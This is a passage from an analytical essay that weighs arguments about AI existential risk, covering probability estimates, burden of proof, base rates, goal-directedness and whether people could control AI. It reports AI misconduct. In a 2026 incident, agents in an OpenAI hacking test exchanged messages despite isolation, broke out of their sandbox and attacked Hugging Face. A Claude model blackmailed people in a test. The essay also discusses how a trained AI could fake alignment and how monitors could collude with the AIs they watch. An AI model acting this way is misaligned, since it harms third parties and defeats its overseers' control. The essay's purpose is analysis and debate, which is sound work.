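Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that any particular reviewer had updated too little, because a consistent pessimist and a consistent optimist could both be reasoning correctly from different views of the world. The correlation matters more to someone who doesn't know which of them to believe. Suppose the pessimist gives each of six stages a 90% chance, the optimist gives each 30%, and you think they are equally likely to be right. Your probability for each stage, taken alone, is 60%, and multiplying six of those gives about 5%. But the pessimist's probability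 that all six stages happen is 53% and the optimist's is less than 0.1%, so yours should be the average, about 27%. If the first three stages then happened, you should be 96% sure that the pessimist was right, and your probability for the fourth should rise from 60% to 88%.

There is also some evidence from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The company Good Judgment asked them how likely each of Carlsmith's six premises was and how likely all six were to be true together, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasters' median probabilities for the individual premises multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave a 1% chance that all six are true. On a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives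 by 2070.

Splitting the argument into stages can't explain the whole gap. The product of a group's median answers needn't equal its median overall answer, and the separate overall question allows another 130 years and assumes AGI. Still, a fivefold difference between the product and the overall answer is a reason to distrust the product. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. One of their largest disagreements was over whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which they thought 40% likely and he thought 95% likely. He regards that as largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to them.

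### The dispute over 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog revived this argument with his five-stage estimate of 2.6% in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, and pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thought Silver's case was different because if Trump won the early stages, he would very likely win the rest. But Bulldog doesn't think it's anywhere near guaranteed that we all die, even if AI is misaligned and gives no warning.

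Harms accuses Bulldog of all three errors. Bulldog had recommended taking "the outside view" on each step, which in practice meant treating each controversial one as quite uncertain. Harms thinks this makes no sense several stages into a detailed hypothetical world, because general uncertainty about that world just produces another middling probability. He also lists routes to doom that the five stages leave out, including the misuse of obedient AIs and a single rogue AI that might hold humanity hostage with a terrible weapon even if nearly all the others were aligned.

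Bulldog's 2.6% estimate covers only misalignment. He gave misuse a separate 8%. If the two don't overlap, his total is about 11%, so quoting 2.6% as his p(doom) would understate it by a factor of about four.

It's harder to tell whether Bulldog updated enough between his two alignment stages. Together, their 70% chances imply a 91% chance that at least one works. If he would have given 91% for alignment as a single stage, splitting it didn't distort his estimate. If he would have said 75%, the split made his estimate more optimistic than his actual view, and his chance of doom should be about 7%.

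Harms and Bulldog disagree less about what to do. Bulldog calls the situation dire and thinks his readers are more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident. He wants the world to do much more to prevent it.

### Are the arguments for doom any better?

*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* grades the doomers' arguments one at a time, as people do with the sceptics'. The arguments it calls bad are long lists of claims, most of them without evidence. The ones it calls weak are roughly that AGI will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that AGI could therefore doom us all.

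The author counts all the weak arguments together as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds of doom. Starting from a prediction market's 13%, the author gets 30%. Doubling the odds would give only 23%, which is still high enough to worry about.

The author ignores long lists of arguments completely, on the grounds that anyone can come up with a hundred arguments for the opposite view. This rule would also exclude Hanania's list of eight objections. A sceptic who wants readers to judge his own side by all its arguments together can't dismiss the other side's arguments because there are many of them.

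One person replied that the arguments for doom are indeed incomplete or bad, but so are the arguments for survival. He compared the debate to people arguing, before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine, about whether a person could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. Both sides could have kept making decent points forever. As it turned out, people often survive and sometimes die, depending on the engineering and the driver. He thinks better arguments about AI would have to specify what kind of AGI people will build, who will control it and how they will try to make it safe.

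Bad arguments can also hurt the doomers' case more than the sceptics'. If there is no good reason to think that AI will have dangerous goals, the conjunctive case for doom fails, however good the arguments for its other steps are. But a bad argument for one particular route to disaster, such as AI killing us with nanotechnology, undermines only that route.

### Is doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues chose to criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book because it comes closest to a canonical case for doom, and so should have contained the doomers' strongest arguments. The book claims that AIs trained with anything like current methods will develop alien preferences and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues found that the chapter meant to establish this offered parables and analogies but effectively no empirical research.

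The book's online appendix does offer some evidence, including a Claude model that blackmailed people in a test and a Grok model that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are human rather than alien, since Hitler was a real person. In November 2025, they also wrote that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although millions use them every day. Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour poor evidence about an AI's motives, because companies train their chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues say this reasoning could explain away any observation. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but that possibility is no reason to believe she is without specific evidence.

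A commenter answered that many arguments for doom have to be logical rather than empirical. An AI too weak to deceive its developers might not try. If a person can work out how a more capable system would hide its goals during training, that's some reason to worry about such systems, even though current ones can't do it.

This is a fair reply, but if seeing AIs misbehave is evidence for doom, then not seeing it has to be evidence against doom, at least slightly. The two effects can differ in size. Suppose there's a 10% chance of seeing some alarming behaviour by now if doom is true and a 5% chance if it's false. Seeing it would double the odds of doom, while not seeing it would lower them by only about 5%. A doomer can therefore consistently treat blackmail as important and friendliness as nearly irrelevant, as long as they chose these probabilities before looking. Barnett and colleagues'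 more serious complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares explain events afterwards without having made clear predictions.

The essay also disputes the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution didn't give humans the goals it was selecting for, so the book argues that training probably won't give AIs the goals we want. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network. But being able to change every connection doesn't help much if nobody knows what changes to make. Another commenter pointed out that developers adjust the connections through a simple scoring rule and a standard update method, which are short enough to fit easily into DNA.

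The best answer to the essay is that the case for doom doesn't need alien preferences. Grace's basic case requires AI to have goals that conflict with ours, and human goals conflict with each other all the time. A superintelligent human might also be a disaster, since some humans are selfish, so showing that an AI's misbehaviour resembles Hitler's isn't very reassuring.

Another participant in the discussion warned that improving an argument can turn it into one its proponents would reject. Yudkowsky and Soares's book does rely on alien preferences, so Barnett and colleagues were entitled to criticise it as written. But they presented the book as the nearest thing to a canonical case for doom, and a reader could accept everything they say about alien preferences and still expect doom for other reasons.

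They have an answer to some of those other reasons. They expect AI to spend a long time powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but too weak to take over, as Microsoft is today, and they think developers will find and fix problems during that period. A commenter doubted the period would be long enough, because our ancestors were cleverer than other animals well before they dominated them, and then *Homo sapiens* quite suddenly caused havoc across the globe.

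### Who has the burden of proof?

Hanania would put the burden of proof on the doomers from the start, because their story is elaborate. He makes a similar complaint about the belief that aliens have visited Earth. That belief requires aliens to exist, want to visit us, be physically able to get here and find the trip worthwhile. It also requires them to be incompetent enough to be caught repeatedly, but only in grainy photographs.

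Carlsmith has some of this doubt about his own argument, which strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. *Contra Hanson on AI risk* responds to a similar complaint, that the doomsday scenario combines many unlikely assumptions supported only by being logically possible. It answers with a general claim about what computers can do: some fairly simple AI designs could plan their way to almost any outcome, so it may not take long to find one. That claim is less like a science-fiction plot, but it still needs defending.

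Another reader of Hanania's essay replied that the future will be science-fictional either way and that people are "just arguing over the subgenre". If superhuman AI arrives, "we will be fine" is a forecast too. It means people will live alongside much cleverer machines and either stay in charge or be lucky in how the machines treat them. Harms thinks we should be as suspicious of this story as of the doom story, since it could also fail in ways nobody has thought of.

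Hanania has one advantage here, because "no doom" covers many futures, including uneventful ones where research stalls, and a claim that covers more futures needs less proof. But this advantage depends on the uneventful futures being likely. If we assume that someone builds superhuman AI, neither side can claim to be predicting the ordinary course of events.

The burden of proof in a debate determines who loses if nobody makes a convincing case. It also differs from the burden before acting, which determines what people may do while they're still unsure. A passenger who announces that a plane will crash has to give reasons if she wants anyone to believe her. But the airline has to show that the plane is safe before selling tickets, and it can't do that by pointing out that nobody has proved the plane will crash.

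Hanania wants those who would restrict AI to carry both burdens. He thinks restricting it could itself be an existential risk, because a civilisation that never becomes more intelligent may eventually fall to a superbug or a nuclear war. The blogger segyges rejects the argument that near-certain doom justifies a long ban on AI, because he doesn't think doom is near-certain. He considers AI dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, perhaps more so, and wants to reduce its risks as we do with other sciences and engineering projects. This wouldn't always favour the developers, since a drug company, for example, has to show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it.

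Nobody can avoid this choice by waiting for the debate to finish. Carlsmith notes that we often bet on the future through our actions, even when we make no explicit forecast. Suppose doom has a 2.6% chance of happening, as Bulldog estimates, and would kill all eight billion people alive today. A measure that removed a tenth of that risk would save about 21 million lives in expectation. That could justify considerable sacrifices, including some delay to AI's benefits, even if nobody has shown that doom is probable.

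Choosing a precaution is harder, especially for doomers who believe in many routes to disaster. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that a remedy for one scenario may make another worse. Restricting the most powerful models to governments and trusted companies could keep them away from dangerous users, but it could also concentrate power in a few hands. Giving everyone access could avoid that concentration but let dangerous users have the models. Each new route to disaster may raise p(doom), but it can also weaken the case for any particular precaution.

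## How do the common objections compare with their strongest versions?

To compare the common objections to AI doom with the best ones, we need to know which are common, and nobody seems to have measured this well. Several people have published lists of objections. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) compiled theirs, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, from sources ranging from newspaper commentary to personal blogs. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts the objections into five families: superintelligent AI won't arrive, it couldn't defeat us, it wouldn't want to, we'll solve the problem in time, or its taking over would be a good thing. Someone who holds the last view could still expect AI to take over. We can learn from these lists which objections exist, but not how often people make them.

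The taxonomy cites a British poll that offers limited evidence. It asked people who put the risk from AI below 1% to explain why. About a third said AI wouldn't be able to defeat humanity, and about a third said it wouldn't want to. But 61% said something else would destroy civilisation first. That reason isn't very reassuring, and none of Hanania's eight objections resembles it.

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, came closest to a representative sample of AI researchers. Gates interviewed 97 of them in early 2022 and, according to *Interviews*, the project's website, chose 92 at random from submissions to two large machine-learning conferences. But few of those invited agreed, and Gates acknowledged that this biased the sample. A comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes this larger group's arguments as generally less carefully thought through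 than those of the five researchers Gates picked individually. So the typical argument can be worse than the best one even among professionals.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews. He turned them into nine statements, some worded in favour of safety work, and asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed. These are the five sceptical statements about risk and safety work:

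| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those who did may have agreed with a statement on the form without giving it as their own reason. Still, none of these objections is a fringe view among the experts who answered.

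Field also found that the objections cluster. People who think AIs will be tools tend to think we can switch them off and that others overstate the risk. They also tend to know less about the arguments on the other side. Of all the experts, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Worried people probably read more about AI risk, so we can't conclude that ignorance causes scepticism. But the clusters give us reason to suspect that several common objections depend on the single assumption that AI is a tool. If they do, they are weaker together than Hanania's arithmetic suggests.

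### Popular arguments that don't deny doom

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to give popular objections a fair hearing in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They took three arguments from opinion pieces, interviews and blogs, rewrote each as premises and a conclusion, and checked whether it worked. They chose the arguments they believed to be "the most popular and frequently cited or implied", without counting how often people make them. They also warned that their reconstructions might not match what any particular critic meant. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so they weren't all neutral judges. They concluded that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to discount existential risk from AI.

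According to the "distraction argument" behind the Scientific American article, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and draws companies and politicians towards future problems, all of which distracts from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. They also note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They accept that there may be some trade-offs between the two kinds of risk.

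A better version would start from those trade-offs, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that keeping powerful models in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but would worsen the ordinary risks of AI by concentrating the market. Pointing out that politicians still pass laws about deepfakes doesn't answer this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replies that most of the restrictions people propose would apply to large companies or whole countries, and would leave room for open-source projects.

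According to the "argument from human frailty", AI can endanger humanity only through human failings, such as recklessness, malice or believing the hype. We already have good reasons to reduce those failings, the argument goes, so we don't need to spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues ask why we shouldn't do both, especially as we may have to study takeover to learn which failings matter. They also doubt that human failings are always to blame, because many researchers, each behaving sensibly, might produce discoveries that are dangerous in combination. If failing to foresee the combination also counts as a human failing, as a defender could say, then every technological accident is due to human failings, and the argument no longer helps us decide what to do differently.

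Neither of these arguments would rule out doom, even if it were sound. The third argument, that people will have chances to intervene, answers the doomers more directly.

One sceptic, who blogs at The Deep Dish, worried about AI doom for years after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* but has since changed his mind. He is still "pretty embarrassed by the quality of arguments from fellow skeptics". He says most of these arguments are either that doom sounds like science fiction or that doomers are the kind of people who would believe in it, for instance because they have reinvented religion.

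He offers two arguments that he thinks are better. One is that a language model can't want anything because it has nothing at stake. Living things act to keep themselves alive, while a chatbot has no equivalent of hunger or fear and loses nothing when it makes a mistake. This is more interesting than "just unplug it", but it's unclear why an AI would need to want things in this sense to be dangerous, since a chess program has nothing at stake either and can still beat human players.

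His other argument, borrowed from the physicist David Deutsch, is that any mind able to create new explanations can also work out better moral ones, so an AI more advanced than us would be morally better too. Readers had pointed out that humans can create explanations and have still killed about two trillion animals since factory farming began. He takes this seriously. He asks why a young AI wouldn't do great damage before it became wise, and admits he has no idea how our first contact with one would go.

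### Past fears that came to nothing

One popular objection is that people have feared other things before and been wrong. Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent AI researchers among the sceptics, compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, according to the blogger algon33. CSIS made a similar argument using past fears about overpopulation and peak oil.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had heard intelligent people make this argument so often that he tried to work out what they could mean. They might mean that most technologies turn out fine, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. They might mean that predictions of the end of the world always fail, but the people who worried about overpopulation didn't think everyone would die, and some predictions of mass death have come true. That leaves the argument that people are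 wrong to worry now because somebody was once wrong to worry. Alexander compares this to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander then noticed that he had once liked an argument of the same form. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who worries about superintelligence, tells the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard discovered how one could work. Alexander had taken this as a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it too draws a conclusion about AI from one mistaken prediction. He decided that such a story can at most refute the few people who are absolutely certain.

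These stories are weak evidence because their likelihood ratio is 1. History contains many groundless fears and many justified ones, so anyone looking for a groundless fear will find one whether or not AI is dangerous. A case drawn at random from all past fears would be slightly better evidence, but Alexander doubts that even this would matter much when we can look at the evidence about AI directly.

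A proper base-rate argument would count all the cases. Its premises are that past fears of a certain kind rarely came true, that the fear of AI doom is of that kind, and that nothing we know about AI in particular outweighs the record. Suppose a historian found fifty serious predictions that some development would wipe out humanity, all of them wrong. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives the next prediction a 1 in 52 chance of being right, or about 2%. Someone who thought the evidence about AI was ten times as likely to appear if doom is true as if it's false should raise that estimate to about 16%. So even if every past prediction had failed, we couldn't dismiss the next one without looking at it.

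This record also couldn't include a correct prediction, because no historian would have survived to count it. We could avoid this problem by including smaller disasters, but then more of the fears turn out to be justified. Alexander mentions tobacco and leaded petrol, which harmed huge numbers of people who hadn't worried enough. Many fears that sound silly now were also partly right. As algon33 points out, machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses did lead to revolutions. The damage was often smaller than anyone expected and the benefits larger, so whether we count these as failed predictions depends on how much damage we require.

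The AI Futures Project compares sceptics who rely on base rates to people who did so early in the COVID pandemic. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a global disaster. "Base-raters" thought the world seldom changes that quickly, even if they couldn't say exactly what would stop the virus. Cowen noted that base-rate thinking is often more reliable than trusting experts, but the base-raters were wrong about COVID. This is only one example, and someone could answer it with the comet scare of 1910, which the AI Futures Project also mentions. The project says it is only asking people not to treat uncertainty as proof of safety.

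Narayanan and Kapoor argue that p(doom) estimates are unreliable because there is no useful class of past events similar to AI. If they're right, sceptics can't use such a class to show that doom is improbable either. Sceptics who think there is such a class still have to let specific evidence override it. As the AI Futures Project says of nuclear war, we might start from a rate of one nuclear conflict in eighty years, but nobody would stick to that figure after watching Vladimir Putin announce a nuclear war on television and press the button.

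The proper version of the argument therefore supports starting with a low probability of doom, though how low depends on which past fears we count. It can't replace examining the arguments about AI, though people usually want to use the coffee story that way.

### Would AI want power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker responds to the fear of a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues quote this as an argument about our chances to intervene, but it also implies that an AI will be malevolent only if somebody makes it so. This is close to Hanania's objection about programmed power-seeking.

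The standard reply is instrumental convergence, which requires no malevolence. Pinker's advice is good but hard to follow, because the people who build a dangerous system may think it is harmless.

Grace's counterarguments are much harder to answer, because she accepts this reasoning and asks which systems it applies to. It works best for a "utility maximiser", a system that always does whatever would bring about the best outcome according to one consistent ranking. No real system can quite do that, because the calculations would be impossible, so real systems fall somewhere on a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, and a cleverer thermostat that also opens and closes the windows is further along. A system near the other end might buy upgrades for your house, fund research and build a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees.

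Useful AI might not need to be strongly goal-directed. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when it's in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make it tidier, and it wouldn't tend to make itself more ambitious. Companies want systems that pursue objectives, but if extreme maximisers cause havoc whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to prefer something milder. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace still expects AI to be more goal-directed than would be best for society, because some of the damage will fall on people other than the customer.

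She also questions whether an inconsistent system would turn itself into a maximiser. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix the inconsistency by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences will still be circular. Grace thinks changes like this would probably be rarer than ones that help, but she doesn't know. Arguments that inconsistency is a disadvantage also don't show how quickly a particular system would get rid of it.

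Even strongly goal-directed AI might have acceptable goals. Humans disagree about values, so an AI's values could differ somewhat from yours and still be no worse than another person's. To show that human value is fragile, doomers say that an AI with all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with a single pleasant moment, repeated forever. Grace replies that people make this kind of omission when they list human values from memory, as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose. AI trained on many photographs of faces hardly ever makes that mistake.

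Doomers have at least two replies. One, which Grace raises herself, is that training might produce an AI that understands its situation and pretends to share our values until it's free to act on its own values. Its own values could be almost anything, however closely its behaviour in training matched what we wanted. The other is that producing typical examples is easier than searching for extreme ones. A program that generates faces only has to make something like the photographs it has seen, but one that searches for the image a face detector scores highest may find something no person would recognise as a face. Similarly, if a powerful AI searches for the best possible future according to values it has learned from us, small errors in those values could lead it to a future that no person would recognise as good.

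Grace's point about time is harder to dismiss. An AI has a reason to take over the world only if it cares about outcomes far enough in the future for the takeover to help. For example, someone trying to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money for chess research. People rarely plan a century ahead, so companies may have little reason to build AIs that do, although long-term goals might emerge by accident.

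If Pinker's suggestion were right, there would be little reason to fear accidental doom. Grace's arguments don't rule it out, and she thinks other people may be able to fill the gaps she found. But the case for doom depends on several claims all being true, so moderate doubts about each can greatly reduce its overall probability. Suppose a doomer gives a 90% chance to AI being dangerously goal-directed and, if it is, a 90% chance to its goals being bad. That makes the chance of both 81%. If the doomer lowers each estimate to 60% because of Grace's arguments, the chance of both falls to 36%.

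### Would people notice and intervene?

In 2016, when asked about AI wiping out humanity, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought people would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though he was more worried about malicious people than about a superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues combine Schmidt's remark with several others into the "checkpoints argument". According to this argument, before a superintelligence could threaten us, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy and give it access to terrible weapons. They could stop at any of these steps, and even after all of them they could switch it off. One group of sceptics adds that an AI would need people to run its power stations and make its chips, so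 it would want to keep us alive, much as we want to keep the plants that produce our oxygen.

As stated, the argument concludes only that people could prevent a disaster, and we would also need to know that they would. Swoboda and colleagues think the opportunities to do so after superintelligence arrives are nearly worthless, because such a machine could copy itself to other computers, hack into weapons systems, earn money on the financial markets and persuade people to help it. They see more promise in deciding not to build it. But that requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop, and none of the leading AI companies joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for.

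Their reply succeeds partly because they define a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every respect, including persuasion and planning. An AI of that kind would probably outwit Schmidt. They say less about the weaker systems that would presumably come first, which people might be able to catch and correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about those weaker systems. In the passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they make roughly four claims:

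1. AI affects the world mainly when people deploy it, so fast progress in the laboratory doesn't mean fast change outside it.
2. People are slow to deploy AI where mistakes are costly. Most programs that predict crime or insurance risk still use decades-old statistics. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate when its makers tested it, then missed two thirds of cases in practice.
3. An AI would have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and a system that misread its instructions would fail those earlier tests.
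4. There are many ways to control AI short of locking it in a box or having a person approve every action. They include audits, automatic monitoring and giving each system access only to what it needs.

This argument is much better than Schmidt's because it only requires people to stay as cautious with unreliable machines as they already are in hospitals and courts. Schmidt's requires someone to spot a plot at the last moment and outwit a superior mind.

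The AI Futures Project answers that the most reckless users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may be cautious about sepsis tools, but in a survey it cites, 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it. It also cites Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as evidence against the idea that AI is tested carefully on less important tasks.

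The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because widespread use doesn't show that people are giving up control. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to do. The AI Futures Project has a better point about AI companies, which are lightly regulated, know how to use their own systems, and want AI to help them build better AI. If the most dangerous systems first do important work at those companies, caution in hospitals won't help.

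The group also doubts that monitoring would work against a very capable AI. It compares ordinary computer security to defending against spammers, and security against a hostile superintelligence to defending against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. A good password helps against spammers but not against Mossad. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their employees are loyal, which is roughly what alignment means for AI. And if the monitoring AIs were misaligned too, they might collude with the AIs they were supposed to watch.

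But the AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability. In its scenario, mediocre control helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. It also agrees that control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable or independent than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. So the two sides disagree mostly about how long ordinary precautions will be enough to control AI.

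Grace gives one reason to think this could be a long time. People are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and work together. A Stone Age genius might spend all day fetching a pot of water, while an average person today can have drinks delivered from across the world. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human might therefore contribute a lot to one research project without coming close to rivalling a whole society. People would also have reasons not to give it much authority, since they wouldn't know whether they could trust it.

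The AI Futures Project replies that nobody would build just one AI. Even if AI never surpassed the smartest humans, companies could run enormous numbers of copies, each thinking many times faster than a person. A hundred thousand cooperating copies would be more like the Manhattan Project than like von Neumann. Whether they would cooperate with one another or with us depends on their goals, so the hope that people will step in partly depends on the hope that AI won't want power.

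Schmidt's popular version of this objection requires only common sense, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's more careful version works only if institutions keep insisting on tests and audits. Narayanan and Kapoor support measures such as transparency rules, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. The AI Futures Project supports these too, and describes the pair as perhaps 75% allies.

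### Has AI research stagnated?

Two of Hanania's objections are predictions that we can compare with events in 2026. One is that AI research will stagnate indefinitely. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests of AI into a single Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch AI gave OpenAI's model of that name a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It also calculated that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so research had not stagnated by September 2026.

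How much this should lower the 35% chance that Hanania gave to stagnation depends on when he expected it to begin. Suppose someone gives a 35% chance to research stalling for good within thirty years, with every year equally likely. After three years without a stall, the chance falls only to about 33%. If they had thought the stall was as likely to begin in the first three years as in the other twenty-seven, it would fall to 21%. Using 21% in Hanania's calculation raises his chance of doom from 12% to 15%.

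However, every year of progress leaves less room for a stall before AI becomes dangerous. We can't tell from a rising index how much room is left, because nobody knows what score a dangerous AI would get.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, since they think AI's effects depend on deployment and would come slowly even if research sped up. Their objection is therefore more robust than Hanania's. But a sceptic who moves from "research will stall" to "deployment will be slow" has adopted a different objection, because slow deployment might only delay doom, which a permanent stall would rule out.

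### Did anyone program the agents to break in?

An incident in July 2026 tested the idea that AI won't seek power unless someone programs it to. OpenAI was measuring how good its AI agents were at hacking when some of them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, drew lessons from the two technical reports OpenAI later published. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents over roughly four and a half days.

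METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scoring them.

People who worry about AI see this as what they predicted. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #35* calls it the first clear demonstration of what happens when alignment fails to keep up with capabilities. OpenAI had put the agents in a sandbox, an enclosed system meant to keep them off the internet. On this reading, nobody gave the agents the goal of getting into another company's computers; they did it because it helped them reach a different goal, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

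Others think the agents did more or less what OpenAI had set them up to do. It was a hacking test, and OpenAI had removed the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. Recorded Future blames governance in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* and complains of inflated claims. Dubach wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and says that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI". Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor interviewed in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), faults OpenAI for judging the model's intent only at the start instead of reassessing the risk as the task went on.

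Both sides can be right about the cause. Better governance might well have prevented the attack, but that doesn't explain why the agents tried it. If Hanania's objection means that AI never seeks access or resources unless someone specifically asks it to, the incident is strong evidence against it. The objection is still tenable if it means only that AI won't seek power for its own sake, but then it gives little reason to think we are safe.

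The incident also bears on better arguments than Hanania's. The Deep Dish claimed that a language model can't take action to control the world because it has nothing at stake. These agents presumably had nothing at stake in that sense, but they acted anyway. They also looked for strange new ways to reach their goal, which Grace's tidying robot would never do. But her point about short-term goals holds up well. An agent that wants to understand a test has little use for power once the test is over, and nothing METR reported suggests that these agents wanted to rule anyone.

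People did notice the attack, and Hugging Face fought back, but it had trouble doing so. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company couldn't use the most advanced models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. Hugging Face learned only later that the attackers were OpenAI's agents, according to the host of a discussion in Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*. Companies have become more willing to stop, though. No leading laboratory paused in 2023, but Kahn's newsletter reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its training.

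The attack is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. They expected unreliable systems to fail tests before anyone trusted them with anything important. These agents did fail while OpenAI was still testing them, but the failure harmed another company.

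## Which arguments reach an audience, and why?

Eric Schmidt asked in one sentence whether people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out. Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument, that institutions will be slow to trust AI with anything important, but it takes them a long essay, so it is much harder to repeat.

An argument can pass through four filters on its way to an audience. Someone has to bother making it, a newspaper or website has to carry it, readers have to share it, and opponents may choose to answer it. Each filter can create a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some arguments are more likely than others to get through. If careless objections to AI doom get through more easily, most of the objections people hear may be poor even if many good ones exist.

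### Who bothers to make the argument?

In a 2023 essay on his doubts about high estimates of p(doom), the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that we should expect the case for AI risk to look better than it is. People who find the danger convincing may spend years building arguments for it, while those who don't will usually work on something else.

Suppose a hundred clever people look into AI doom and ten are convinced. Those ten each spend five years on the subject, while the other ninety each spend a weekend writing down their doubts. In total, the believers have put in fifty years of work, compared with 180 days for the doubters. A newcomer who reads everything will find the case for doom much better developed, even though nine out of ten people who considered it weren't persuaded.

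Some people in this debate fit the pattern. Carlsmith, Soares and Harms have all worked on AI risk professionally, while Hanania listed his eight objections in a single essay. But some doubters stay in the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor have written about AI at length, and Grace, who has studied the case for doom closely, has made some of the most careful objections to it.

Sempere's point also depends on why the doubters left. If they found a flaw in the argument and never wrote it down, a newcomer is missing evidence against doom, but if they were just bored, we can't infer much about AI from their absence.

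One reply is that the AI industry has plenty of money and an obvious motive to argue the other way. In August 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, was launching with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Barnett and colleagues also wrote their essay for an AI company.

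Industry has had good access to reporters too. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British newspapers and broadcasters. In that study, nearly 60% of the articles were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

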